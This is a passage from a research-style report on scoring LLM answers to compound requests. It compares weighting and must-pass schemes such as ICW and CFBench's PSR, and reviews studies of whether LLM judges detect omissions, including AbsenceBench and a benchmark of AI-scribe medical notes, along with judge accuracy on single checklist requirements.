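| RewardBench (Chat-Hard) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2 (Precise-IF) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.762 |

ICW was more accurate than equal weights on all six, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. Direct weights did slightly worse than equal weights on RM-Bench and Chat-Hard, and helped by less than one point on the others, so asking a model for numbers does not reliably improve accuracy. More elaborate versions of direct weighting did better. For example, averaging several sets of weights from the same model reached 0.756 on Precise-IF.

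The pairwise format also affects accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had the model compare all the pairs in a single prompt, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758. Without the consistency check, accuracy on Chat-Hard fell from 0.818 to 0.804. Both results were slightly below the accuracy achieved with equal weights.

Yang and colleagues chose both α and the consistency threshold separately for each test set. If they made these choices using the same pairs they report results on, the figures for ICW are somewhat too high. This probably doesn't explain ICW's whole advantage, because it beat the strongest rival on average over four of the test sets at every value of α they tried from 2 upwards. But its lead over the best rival on each set was small, at 0.2 points on ResearchQA and Chat-Hard and at most 1.3 points on any set.

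Some of the gain over equal weights may come from breaking ties rather than from correcting wrong rankings. If two answers each meet four of five requirements, equal weights give them the same score and earn half a point for the tie. Almost any unequal weights will rank one answer higher.

Of the six test sets, Precise-IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, is the closest to compound requests and shows the largest gain. But in the comparisons, the model is prompted to rank the user's explicit requirements above general quality, and a model wrote the checklists for this test set. If those checklists mix the user's instructions with general qualities such as clarity, much of the gain could come from separating the two.

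This is less useful when the user has stated every requirement, as in the hotel request. Under the prompt, the model must answer "neutral" unless the request gives a reason to prefer one item, and the hotel request gives no obvious reason to prefer the summary to the labels. The model must also treat a restatement of the whole task as less important than a specific, unique requirement. That could reduce the weight of "Does the answer include hotel reviews?", which an evaluator might consider one of the two most important questions.

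Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about weighting. They also kept the checklists and verdicts the same and changed only how the verdicts were combined. In their baseline, a model gave each item an importance score from 1 to 5, which became its weight. They compared this with a scheme that adjusts weights for overlap between items, with combining the items group by group in a tree, and with both changes together:

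| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores from 1 to 5 | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Adjusted for overlap | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Combined in groups | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Both | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The only improvement was 0.27 points, with one of the two judges. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the checklist matters more than how an evaluator adds up its items. Changing the weighting scheme brought no consistent gain, but their baseline already uses weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether weights are better than no weights.

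The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues tested seven rivals to ICW on RubricBench, including the overlap scheme that Qian and colleagues used. All seven weighting methods scored between 0.774 and 0.782, so the choice among them made less than a point of difference there as well. The disagreement is mainly about whether an independent test would reproduce ICW's further gain, to 0.795.

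Other choices affect accuracy more than the weights do. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers and 80.2% when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Qian and colleagues raised accuracy on the same test set from 58.6% to 64.3% by replacing checklists that a model wrote in one go with checklists from their own, more careful procedure, though this brought no improvement on Precise-IF. An evaluator with limited time would probably gain more from a better judge or better questions than from better weights.

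### Must-pass requirements

Weights cannot express the idea that nothing makes up for a missing summary. For that, the evaluator needs a must-pass requirement, whose failure sinks the whole score. CFBench's third score, the Priority Satisfaction Rate (PSR), combines this idea with partial credit. Zhang and colleagues labelled every requirement in the benchmark as primary or secondary. On average, 1.84 of a request's 4.24 requirements are primary. The calculation for each request is:

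- If the answer fails any primary requirement, the request fails.
- If the answer meets them all, its score is 0.5 + 0.5A, where A is the share of secondary requirements it meets.
- The request passes if this score is above 0.8.

The PSR is the fraction of requests that pass. Since 0.5 + 0.5A is above 0.8 only when A is above 0.6, the rule amounts to meeting every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones. The number of failures it allows depends on the length of the list:

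| Secondary requirements | Failures allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 |
| 6 or 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 |

Suppose the two primary requirements of the hotel request are that the reviews and the summary exist. Answer A then fails at once. Answer B meets both, along with five of the six secondary requirements, so it scores 0.92 and passes. All-or-nothing scoring failed both answers, and weighting gave A more than half the credit. Many users would probably agree more with the PSR's verdicts.

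For a request with only one or two secondary requirements, the PSR is the same as all-or-nothing scoring. The two scores therefore differ more on requests with more requirements. GPT-4o fully satisfied 86.8% of the requests in CFBench's easier half, and its PSR there was 88.8%. In the harder half, which has more requirements per request, the figures were 43.8% and 58.2%. The choice of score can also change how models rank. On the whole benchmark, GPT-4o had a slightly higher pass rate than DeepSeek-V3 but a slightly lower PSR (73.5% against 74.0%).

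Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of 0.8 from users' average satisfaction with a set of answers, which is a better basis than a round number. But they don't say how many users took part or how closely satisfaction matched the threshold. They also suggest that users tolerate failures on secondary requirements more readily when a request has many requirements. They infer this from the PSR, which falls less steadily than the pass rate as requests get longer. But the formula allows more failures on longer lists of requirements, so the pattern would appear whatever users thought.

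As a further test, three experts scored 100 answers from a small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Their scores agreed well with the PSR when GPT-4o was the judge (a kappa of 0.77), and less well with the scores GPT-4o gave directly (0.60). This supports the PSR over a single overall rating. But the comparison leaves out the benchmark's other two scores, so the advantage could come from using a checklist at all rather than from prioritizing some requirements.

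Several of the same researchers used a stricter rule for their company's own product. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside experts assess the company's assistant on understanding of the user's intent, accuracy of the result, language quality, and safety. The main score is the percentage of answers that meet all the criteria. Lin and colleagues justify it, like the PSR, on the grounds that it matches how users perceive answers. The two rules are compatible if the four criteria are broad enough that failing any of them would spoil an answer, which missing a word limit does not always do.

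An evaluator can also turn a heavily weighted requirement into a must-pass one by setting a cutoff for the weighted share. A requirement becomes must-pass if its share of the total weight is greater than 100% minus the cutoff. In the hotel example with weights of 5, each key question has 31% of the weight. With a cutoff of 70%, an answer that fails either key question scores at most 69% and cannot pass. An answer that meets both can fail up to four of the other six questions and still pass. Evaluators who combine weights with a cutoff should check which requirements have become must-pass, because they may have made some so unintentionally.

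The wording of a must-pass question matters as much as the choice of topic. Question 6, "Is there a summary?", is easy to satisfy. An answer with ten perfect reviews and a two-sentence summary that misses the key points would meet both primary requirements and five of the six secondary ones, so it would pass under the PSR. It would fail if the evaluator instead made question 8 must-pass, which asks whether the summary captures the sentiment and key points. An answer with no summary would also fail question 8. But question 8 requires more judgement than question 6, and a wrong verdict on a must-pass question can change the whole result.

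### Who should decide what matters?

Users seldom rank their requirements, and the same request can come from people with different priorities. For the user in the first section whose software accepts only one sentence per customer, question 3 might deserve a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1:

| Scoring method | Answer A (no summary) | Answer B (one review too long) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62.5% | 87.5% |
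| Weight of 5 for the existence of the reviews and of the summary | 56% | 94% |
| Weight of 5 for one-sentence reviews | 75% | 58% |
| PSR, with the existence of the reviews and of the summary as primary | Fail | Pass |
| All-or-nothing | Fail | Fail |

The evaluator can't tell from the request that A is the better answer, because the request doesn't mention the software. If the user had mentioned it, the evaluator should have taken it into account. A stated purpose is better evidence of importance than the order of the requirements or how much the user wrote about each.

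Experts have a strong claim to set the weights when the user may not know what is at stake. The clinician with the haemophilia patient never asked whether to call for help, yet HealthBench's physicians gave that advice more points than anything else on the checklist. But experts can overrule a user. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, someone demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The checklist items shown reward caution and advising the user to see a professional. DR. INFO declined to name a cause and got full marks. Declining was sensible medicine, but the score measures what physicians think the user needed, not whether the user got what they asked for.

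For an ordinary compound request, such as one for reviews and a summary, nobody has comparable expertise in what the user wants. Wang and colleagues' annotators record separately whether the user stated a requirement or the task only implies it. A reader can then see whether an agent lost credit for ignoring what the user said or for failing to anticipate an unstated requirement.

Models can assign weights cheaply, but they agree poorly about importance without a written guide, as the next section explains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also lack the knowledge to compare requirements in specialised fields such as health care, and suggest including expert comparisons. ICW would make this fairly easy, since an expert would only have to say which of two items matters more. The method could then turn both human and model decisions into weights.

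When there is no other evidence, a reasonable default is to make the main substance of each sub-request must-pass and give the conditions modest weights. The user asked for each part separately, so an answer that omits one has probably failed at something the user cared about. The default needs exceptions for conditions that can make an answer unusable if they aren't met, such as a file format or a legal word limit.

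Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing any answers. Otherwise, they could choose weights that favour a particular model, perhaps without meaning to. ICW has this safeguard because its weights depend only on the request and the checklist.

The evaluator can also test how much the choice of weights matters. Changing the weights doesn't change the verdict on each requirement, so the evaluator can easily recalculate a benchmark's scores with equal weights, with expert weights and with a few must-pass requirements. If one model leads under all of them, nobody needs to settle exactly how important each requirement is. If the leader changes, the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on the user's priorities and show which requirements are responsible.

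## Does an LLM judge notice that a part is missing?

LLM judges often miss omissions when the prompt simply asks whether anything is missing. They are much better at detecting errors in a text than omissions. They detect more omissions if they first list what the text should contain and then check for each item. But in the most detailed study so far, which used medical notes, even the best methods missed well over half of the omissions planted in the main test. No published test appears to cover whether judges detect a missing part in a long answer to a compound request.

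### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple form of the problem. A model receives a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and has to list exactly the deleted lines. The documents are poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. Since the model sees both versions, it needs no outside knowledge, and a short program could solve every case.

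The score is F1, which penalises a model both for deleted lines it misses and for lines it lists by mistake:

F1 = 2 × correctly listed lines / (lines listed + lines deleted)

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71%, while GPT-4o averaged 42%. Number sequences were fairly easy for the strongest models, but none scored above 40% on the code changes.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether three of the models could spot inserted lines, which came from a Harry Potter dataset. All three scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. On deletions, they had scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code changes. Part of this gap may come from the choice of insertions, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code. Lines from elsewhere in the same document would have made a fairer comparison.

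The proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on relevant text elsewhere as they process each piece. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick.

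This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would make the task easier under almost any theory. An evaluator also can't add such markers to a real answer without already knowing what is missing.

Reasoning helped a little, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 64% to 71%. It also added about 8,000 tokens per document, nearly three times the average document's length. Newer models would probably do better, but there appear to be no published AbsenceBench scores for them. Fu and colleagues caution that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice subtler gaps, such as a missing step in an argument.

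Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same asymmetry when models review an answer key, the list of answers that a grader should accept. They added some wrong answers to the keys and removed some right ones. After subtracting the models' false alarms on faultless keys, they found that the models detected about 30% of the additions and 9% of the omissions, and the 9% was not clearly above zero. They argue that a reviewer can challenge a wrong answer because it is on the page, but has to come up with a missing answer before noticing that it is absent.

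### Medical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed test of judges is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three earlier audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. Developers often check the notes with an LLM judge that reads them alongside the transcript and flags problems.

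To measure whether a judge catches omissions, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the standard. Of the 98 that Fox and colleagues audited from two public collections, every one had at least one material discrepancy with its own transcript. They therefore built most of the omission pairs as follows:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls check the list.
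2. Models repair the reference note until it agrees with the list. This is the intact note.
3. A model maps every place where the note states each fact.
4. A model deletes one fact, either everywhere or only in the main place that states it.
5. Models from two different families check that the deletion worked and that the note still reads naturally. The researchers discard any pair that fails.

Removing a fact completely was hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the final check, so confidence that a fact is missing depends on models checking other models' work. In a separate test, the first step, extraction, found 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations.

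The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a twin that differs by one fact. The twin lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered one in the other 202. The main test uses 495 pairs because the other five came from consultations the researchers had used to develop a prompt.

They scored judges in two ways. For the paired score, the judge rates the intact and flawed notes separately, and the score is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower rating, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For the second measure, the judge sees one note and either flags it or doesn't. This is closer to real use, where there is no intact version to compare with. The share of flawed notes the judge flags means little without its false-alarm rate (the share of intact notes it flags), because a judge that flagged every note would catch every omission.

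### Eight ways of asking

Fox and colleagues created eight judges by varying three choices. Each judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times, with the eight results averaged. All the judges used the same GPT model with reasoning switched off.

| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
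|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
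| Both | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired scores run from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the four judges that checked completeness scored at most 0.634 on omissions. The first four were not asked to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The judge with the highest omission score rated the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs, the same in 41% and higher in the rest.

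None of the eight judges was much use for detecting omissions in single notes. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. The judges that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind. Moving the cutoff would not have helped, because the scores for intact and incomplete notes overlapped almost entirely.

### Why did better prompts help so little?

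Fox and colleagues argue that "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to check, because an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves no text in the note to compare with the transcript. Rewording the question may make the judge readier to flag a note without making it better at distinguishing notes with omissions from notes without them. In the table, adding completeness to the yes/no prompt raised detection from about 10% to about 40%, but false alarms rose nearly as much. Asking eight times improved the paired score on omissions by an average of 0.036.

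One change to a judge's prompt improved detection of omissions without adding false alarms. Fox and colleagues at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, tested a judge from the company's production system. Its prompt stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement didn't improve detection, which was then 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6% while false alarms stayed at 12.1%, though the paired score was still only 0.556.

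They also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. In the main trial, the best rewrite of an ordinary judge prompt raised the paired score by only 0.004 on consultations GEPA had not seen. A rewrite of a prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points on the consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on the unseen ones.

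However, GEPA tested every candidate prompt with reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. In an earlier trial, the winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This method was promising, but the judge couldn't carry it out within the token limit. So the results are weak evidence of what prompt optimisation could achieve with a reasoning model.

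### Listing the facts and checking each one

List-then-check judging replaces one open question with many narrow ones. Fox and colleagues' main version separates the work into stages:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second stage drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
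3. The judge decides whether each fact is present in the note, and a further check looks again at any that it marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the intact notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions rated critical in the benchmark, and each flag identifies the missing fact.

The second version uses the winning prompt from the earlier optimisation trial, but now lets the model reason. In a single call, the model lists the facts, checks them and scores the note out of 10. Intact notes nearly always scored exactly 10, so any lower score is treated as a flag. Counting only notes flagged in at least two of three runs, this version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. A call costs about 5 cents, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it doesn't explain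 why a note was flagged.

Most of the pipeline's advantage over an ordinary judge comes from giving a separate verdict on each fact. On the 131 omission pairs that the researchers withheld from the optimiser, an ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.570. It reached 0.634 when its prompt included the pipeline's list of facts but it still gave a single overall score. A simpler pipeline, which lists the facts and gives a verdict on each but doesn't grade them, reached 0.786. The list alone therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement.

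The list still has to be reasonably complete, because separate verdicts can't reveal a missing fact that isn't on it. Another judge wrote its own checklist of about 25 items and answered them one by one, but scored only 0.647 on the full set of pairs. A version with about 62 facts scored 0.817.

#### Turning the verdicts into a flag

Detection also depends on how the system combines the verdicts, a choice similar to the one between partial-credit and all-or-nothing scoring. A partial-credit method calculates the share of facts present in the note and flags notes below a cutoff. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. With a cutoff that flagged 2.1% of the intact notes, this method caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note with a critical fact judged absent caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm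 rate, using the same verdicts.

Requiring every fact causes the opposite error, flagging notes that are intact. The version with 62 facts flagged any note that didn't cover its whole list, which included 98.7% of the intact notes. If only the critical and supporting facts counted, the pipeline would catch 59.0% of the omissions but still flag 35.7% of the intact notes, because good notes routinely leave out facts of middling importance. The rule that worked best required only the critical facts.

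List-then-check judging can also make a judge worse at finding invented content, because a note that mentions an allergy the patient doesn't have can still contain every fact on the list. When the pipeline's verdicts were averaged into a score, its paired score for added or altered facts was 0.661, well below that of all eight ordinary judges. The single-call version, which also reads the note as a whole, reached 0.978. An evaluator who uses such a pipeline should therefore also run an ordinary accuracy check.

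#### Did the pipeline have an unfair advantage?

The pipeline finds omissions much as the researchers created them, by listing facts from the transcript, and it uses the same model to do so. It was therefore likely to list the facts they had removed. The version with 62 facts weakens this objection, because it extracted the facts with different prompts and a different model, yet did about as well on the unseen pairs as the simpler pipeline (0.801 against 0.786). A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgement came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and Composo designed the pipeline. The company has released its prompts, note pairs and judgements on the benchmark, so others can test the result.

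The results were less clear when Fox and colleagues tested their methods on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. A separate panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no fault in the other 174.

| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no known fault flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
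| Single-call list-then-check | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both list-then-check methods caught more omissions than on the constructed notes but also raised far more alarms. Some alarms on notes with no known fault were probably correct, since those notes may still lack something. With its cutoff lowered from 10 to 8, the single-call version flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others, slightly better on both counts than the ordinary judge. The researchers chose that cutoff using the same notes, so the result might be weaker on a fresh sample. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it appeared to name the same missing fact as the panel, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

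### Reasoning and a second model

Since the eight ordinary judges ran without reasoning, Fox and colleagues reran several prompts with a high reasoning setting on the unseen omission pairs:

| Prompt | Paired score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness, scored 0–10 | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
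| Optimiser's list-then-check prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Simpler pipeline, with a verdict on each fact | 0.786 | Not tested |

Reasoning narrowed the gap between the plain judge and the simpler pipeline by nearly half, but it didn't remove the asymmetry. Scores on added or altered facts also rose, although this part of the test had only 20 such pairs.

The first and fourth rows also weaken the case for the single-call version of list-then-check. When the judge had room to reason under both prompts, the plain prompt ranked the notes as well as the one that told the judge to list the facts. The listing prompt's remaining advantage is that the judge scored intact notes at exactly 10, which makes it easy to set a cutoff, but nobody tested whether the plain prompt would do the same. The pipeline is therefore better evidence for list-then-check judging.

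A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did worse on omissions than on added or altered facts with two of the eight prompts. Its paired scores were 0.551 and 0.683 for omissions, and 0.951 and 0.961 for added or altered facts. But it was much better than the GPT model at judging single notes. With a plain prompt that asked for one score on accuracy and completeness, it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the intact ones. Flagging every note that scored below 10 would have caught 44.9% of the omissions with 9.6% false alarms.

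Fox and colleagues call detection usable if its rate clearly exceeds the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. By that definition, detection with a plain prompt was usable on Gemini. They caution that the 44.9% depends on intact notes scoring exactly 10, which may not hold elsewhere, but the same is true of their single-call method. Gemini also used a little reasoning, which its provider doesn't let users switch off, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. Their conclusion that ordinary judges can't usefully detect omissions therefore applies to one GPT model with reasoning switched off, and newer models may do considerably better.

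List-then-check judging still had an advantage with Gemini. When Gemini did the checking in the two pipelines, their paired scores on the unseen omission pairs were 0.798 and 0.824, against 0.668 for Gemini as a plain judge. The lead was smaller on single notes, where the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions and the plain judge caught 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

### When the missing fact appears somewhere else

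In 57 of the omission pairs, the fact is missing from its main place in the note but still appears elsewhere. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single-call version flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate. The best ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.526, and extra reasoning didn't help.

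Whether this is a failure depends on what the note is for. A judge that calls the fact present is right in the sense that someone who reads the whole note can still find it. But the repeated statement was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only at the examination section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

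An LLM judge can overlook a missing part of a compound request when the content of that part appears elsewhere in the answer. Suppose a user asks a model to list the dates in a letter and draft a reply, and the model writes only the reply, which mentions all the dates. A judge that checks whether the answer includes the dates will pass it, although the list is missing. The judge should check whether the answer contains a separate list of dates.

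### Which omissions matter?

The pipeline relies on a model to decide which facts are critical. When two models graded the same facts without written guidance, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.177). With a guide that described each grade, a pair of models reached 0.662. The guide may not account for all of this difference, because the first pair came from the same model family and graded 171 facts, while the second came from different families and graded 683.

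A clinician with no other role in the study also applied the guide to 12 findings, agreeing with the existing grades on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. Even with a guide, however, models may disagree with a particular expert about which facts are critical. The physician author reviewed ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule and at first considered only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician considered six critical and all ten clinically important.

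An evaluator who wants a model to set weights or choose must-pass requirements should first write down what makes a requirement essential.

### Do people notice omissions?

Fox and colleagues cite an experiment on human reviewers, whom they didn't test themselves. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. People may therefore miss many omissions but, unlike LLM judges, be no worse at catching them than at catching factual errors.

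That is only one study, and its task was different. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, suggests that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to identify because they have to recognise what is absent. People's detection rates also vary widely. In one of the other studies that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. In another, individual radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports. So there is not yet good evidence on whether a person or an LLM judge would more often notice a missing part of a long answer.

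### What does this mean for compound requests?

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the existing test closest to an ordinary chatbot conversation. Three models judged the completeness of chatbot answers to people's health questions, using a simple rating, a detailed scale or a checklist. AUC here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, apart from one set of results that the paper excluded as circular. To find 90% of the incomplete answers with these judges, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

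Giving the judges examples and an instruction to look for gaps mostly made them more likely to call an answer incomplete. On one set of questions, these additions raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 Mini flagged from 39% to 57% but lowered its AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that such changes do not improve the judges' ability to tell complete answers from incomplete ones, although Llama 3.3's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 in the same test.

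Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions that would make the activity unsafe. The user had not asked for any of this information. An answer counted as incomplete if it left out information a patient would need to stay safe, so judging completeness required knowing what an expert would add.

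A compound request makes omissions easier to notice because the user names the parts. In the hotel-review request, for example, the user explicitly asks for reviews and a summary. Having the missing item in the input isn't enough, though. Models overlooked omissions in AbsenceBench even though the original poem contained every deleted line, and in the medical test even though the transcript contained every missing fact. But a compound request usually has only a few parts to look for, instead of dozens of facts or hundreds of lines, and a missing part usually leaves a much bigger gap than a missing fact. Judges will therefore probably notice a missing summary more often than Fox and colleagues' judges noticed a missing fact, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

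A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could collect complete answers to long compound requests, remove the part of each answer that addresses one sub-request, and edit the surrounding text so that no heading or reference reveals the gap. They could then compare a judge that gives an overall score with one that lists the sub-requests and checks for each. They should also report false alarms on the intact answers. The test should include requests that mention a part only in passing, and answers that cover a part's content under another heading.

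Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to list the sub-requests before judging and ask for a separate verdict on each. Putting the list into a prompt that still asks for one overall score would probably lose much of the benefit, as it did with the medical notes. A checklist already includes questions such as "Is there a summary?", so both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scoring can use this method. The judge may still answer some of the questions wrongly.

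The list then becomes the weak point, because neither score can reflect the omission of a part that isn't on it. Chen and colleagues found that models are worse at writing out a complete set of acceptable answers than at judging whether a given answer belongs in it, and that they mostly err by leaving answers out. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed this gap on a task where the prompt stated a simple rule, such as picking every word with a double letter from a short list. A compound request also states what to look for, but in ordinary prose, where a model can overlook a part in the middle of a sentence. A person can check a list of five or six sub-requests against the original message in a few seconds, and a benchmark needs this check only once per request.

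## How accurate are judgements made part by part, and how do their errors affect each score?

The best LLM judges now match human verdicts on about 95% of clearly worded requirements, but they do much worse on requirements that are open to dispute. A small error rate per requirement usually changes a partial-credit score by a few points, but on a long request it can cause all-or-nothing scoring to fail half of the perfect answers.

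### Accuracy on single requirements

Peng, Qi and colleagues, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled cases, each pairing one long piece of AI work with one requirement. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that guesses scores 50%.

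Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. On records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 89.4%. Human annotators, whose verdicts helped determine the final labels, scored 94.5% and 90.5% respectively, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. But Peng and colleagues had first removed requirements that were subjective or combined several conditions, and many checklists contain both kinds.

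Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, did the opposite and collected requirements that judges disagree about. Their 3,486 cases also pair one answer with one requirement. The requirements come from INFOBENCH, CFBench, ComplexBench, AdvancedIF and two other benchmarks, and nine open models wrote the answers. Models also produced most of the labels:

1. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V3.2) go through the whole checklist in one call. The researchers discard every requirement on which all four agree.
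2. The same four judge each remaining requirement separately and give reasons. If they now agree, the case joins the easy set, which has 2,034 cases.
3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, read the four judges' reasons and give their own verdicts. If those two agree, the case joins the hard set, which has 1,452 cases. The researchers discard the others.

Even the easy set therefore contains only requirements that four capable judges disagreed on at first. Together, the two sets make up 17% of the original requirements, so accuracy on them will be lower than in ordinary use. The labels are also imperfect, matching the verdict of two human annotators on 85% of a random sample of 160.

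| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |

The hard set is biased against some judges and in favour of others. It includes only cases on which the first four judges disagreed twice, so at least one of them had to be wrong each time. That partly explains the low score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the four. Every label in the set is a verdict o3 gave after reading the other judges' reasons, so o3 ranks first, as expected. Even so, when o3 judged the same cases afresh, it contradicted its own labels about 15% of the time.

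Two of the 13 types of requirement in *RUBRICEVAL* come close to testing for omission. "Content inclusion" means that the answer must contain something specific, such as a recommended length of stay for each destination in an itinerary. "Task completion" means that it must carry out a task or produce a particular item. Plain accuracy over both sets was:

| Judge | Content inclusion | Task completion | All types |
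|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.8% | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| o3-mini | 80.6% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 66.3% | 71.2% |

Judges were about as accurate on content inclusion as on requirements in general. A specific question about whether something is present therefore does not seem unusually hard, unlike an open question about what is missing. Three of the four judges did worse on task completion. Neither requirement type isolates the case where a whole sub-request is absent, and these figures don't show whether the judges were too strict or too lenient.

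### One call per requirement or one per checklist?

A judge can give a separate verdict on every requirement in a single call, or the evaluator can make a new call for each requirement. Software such as *AutoChecklist* (2026) offers both. Pan and colleagues compared them on a sample of their easy and hard cases, with and without asking the judge to reason before its verdict:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
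|---|---|---|
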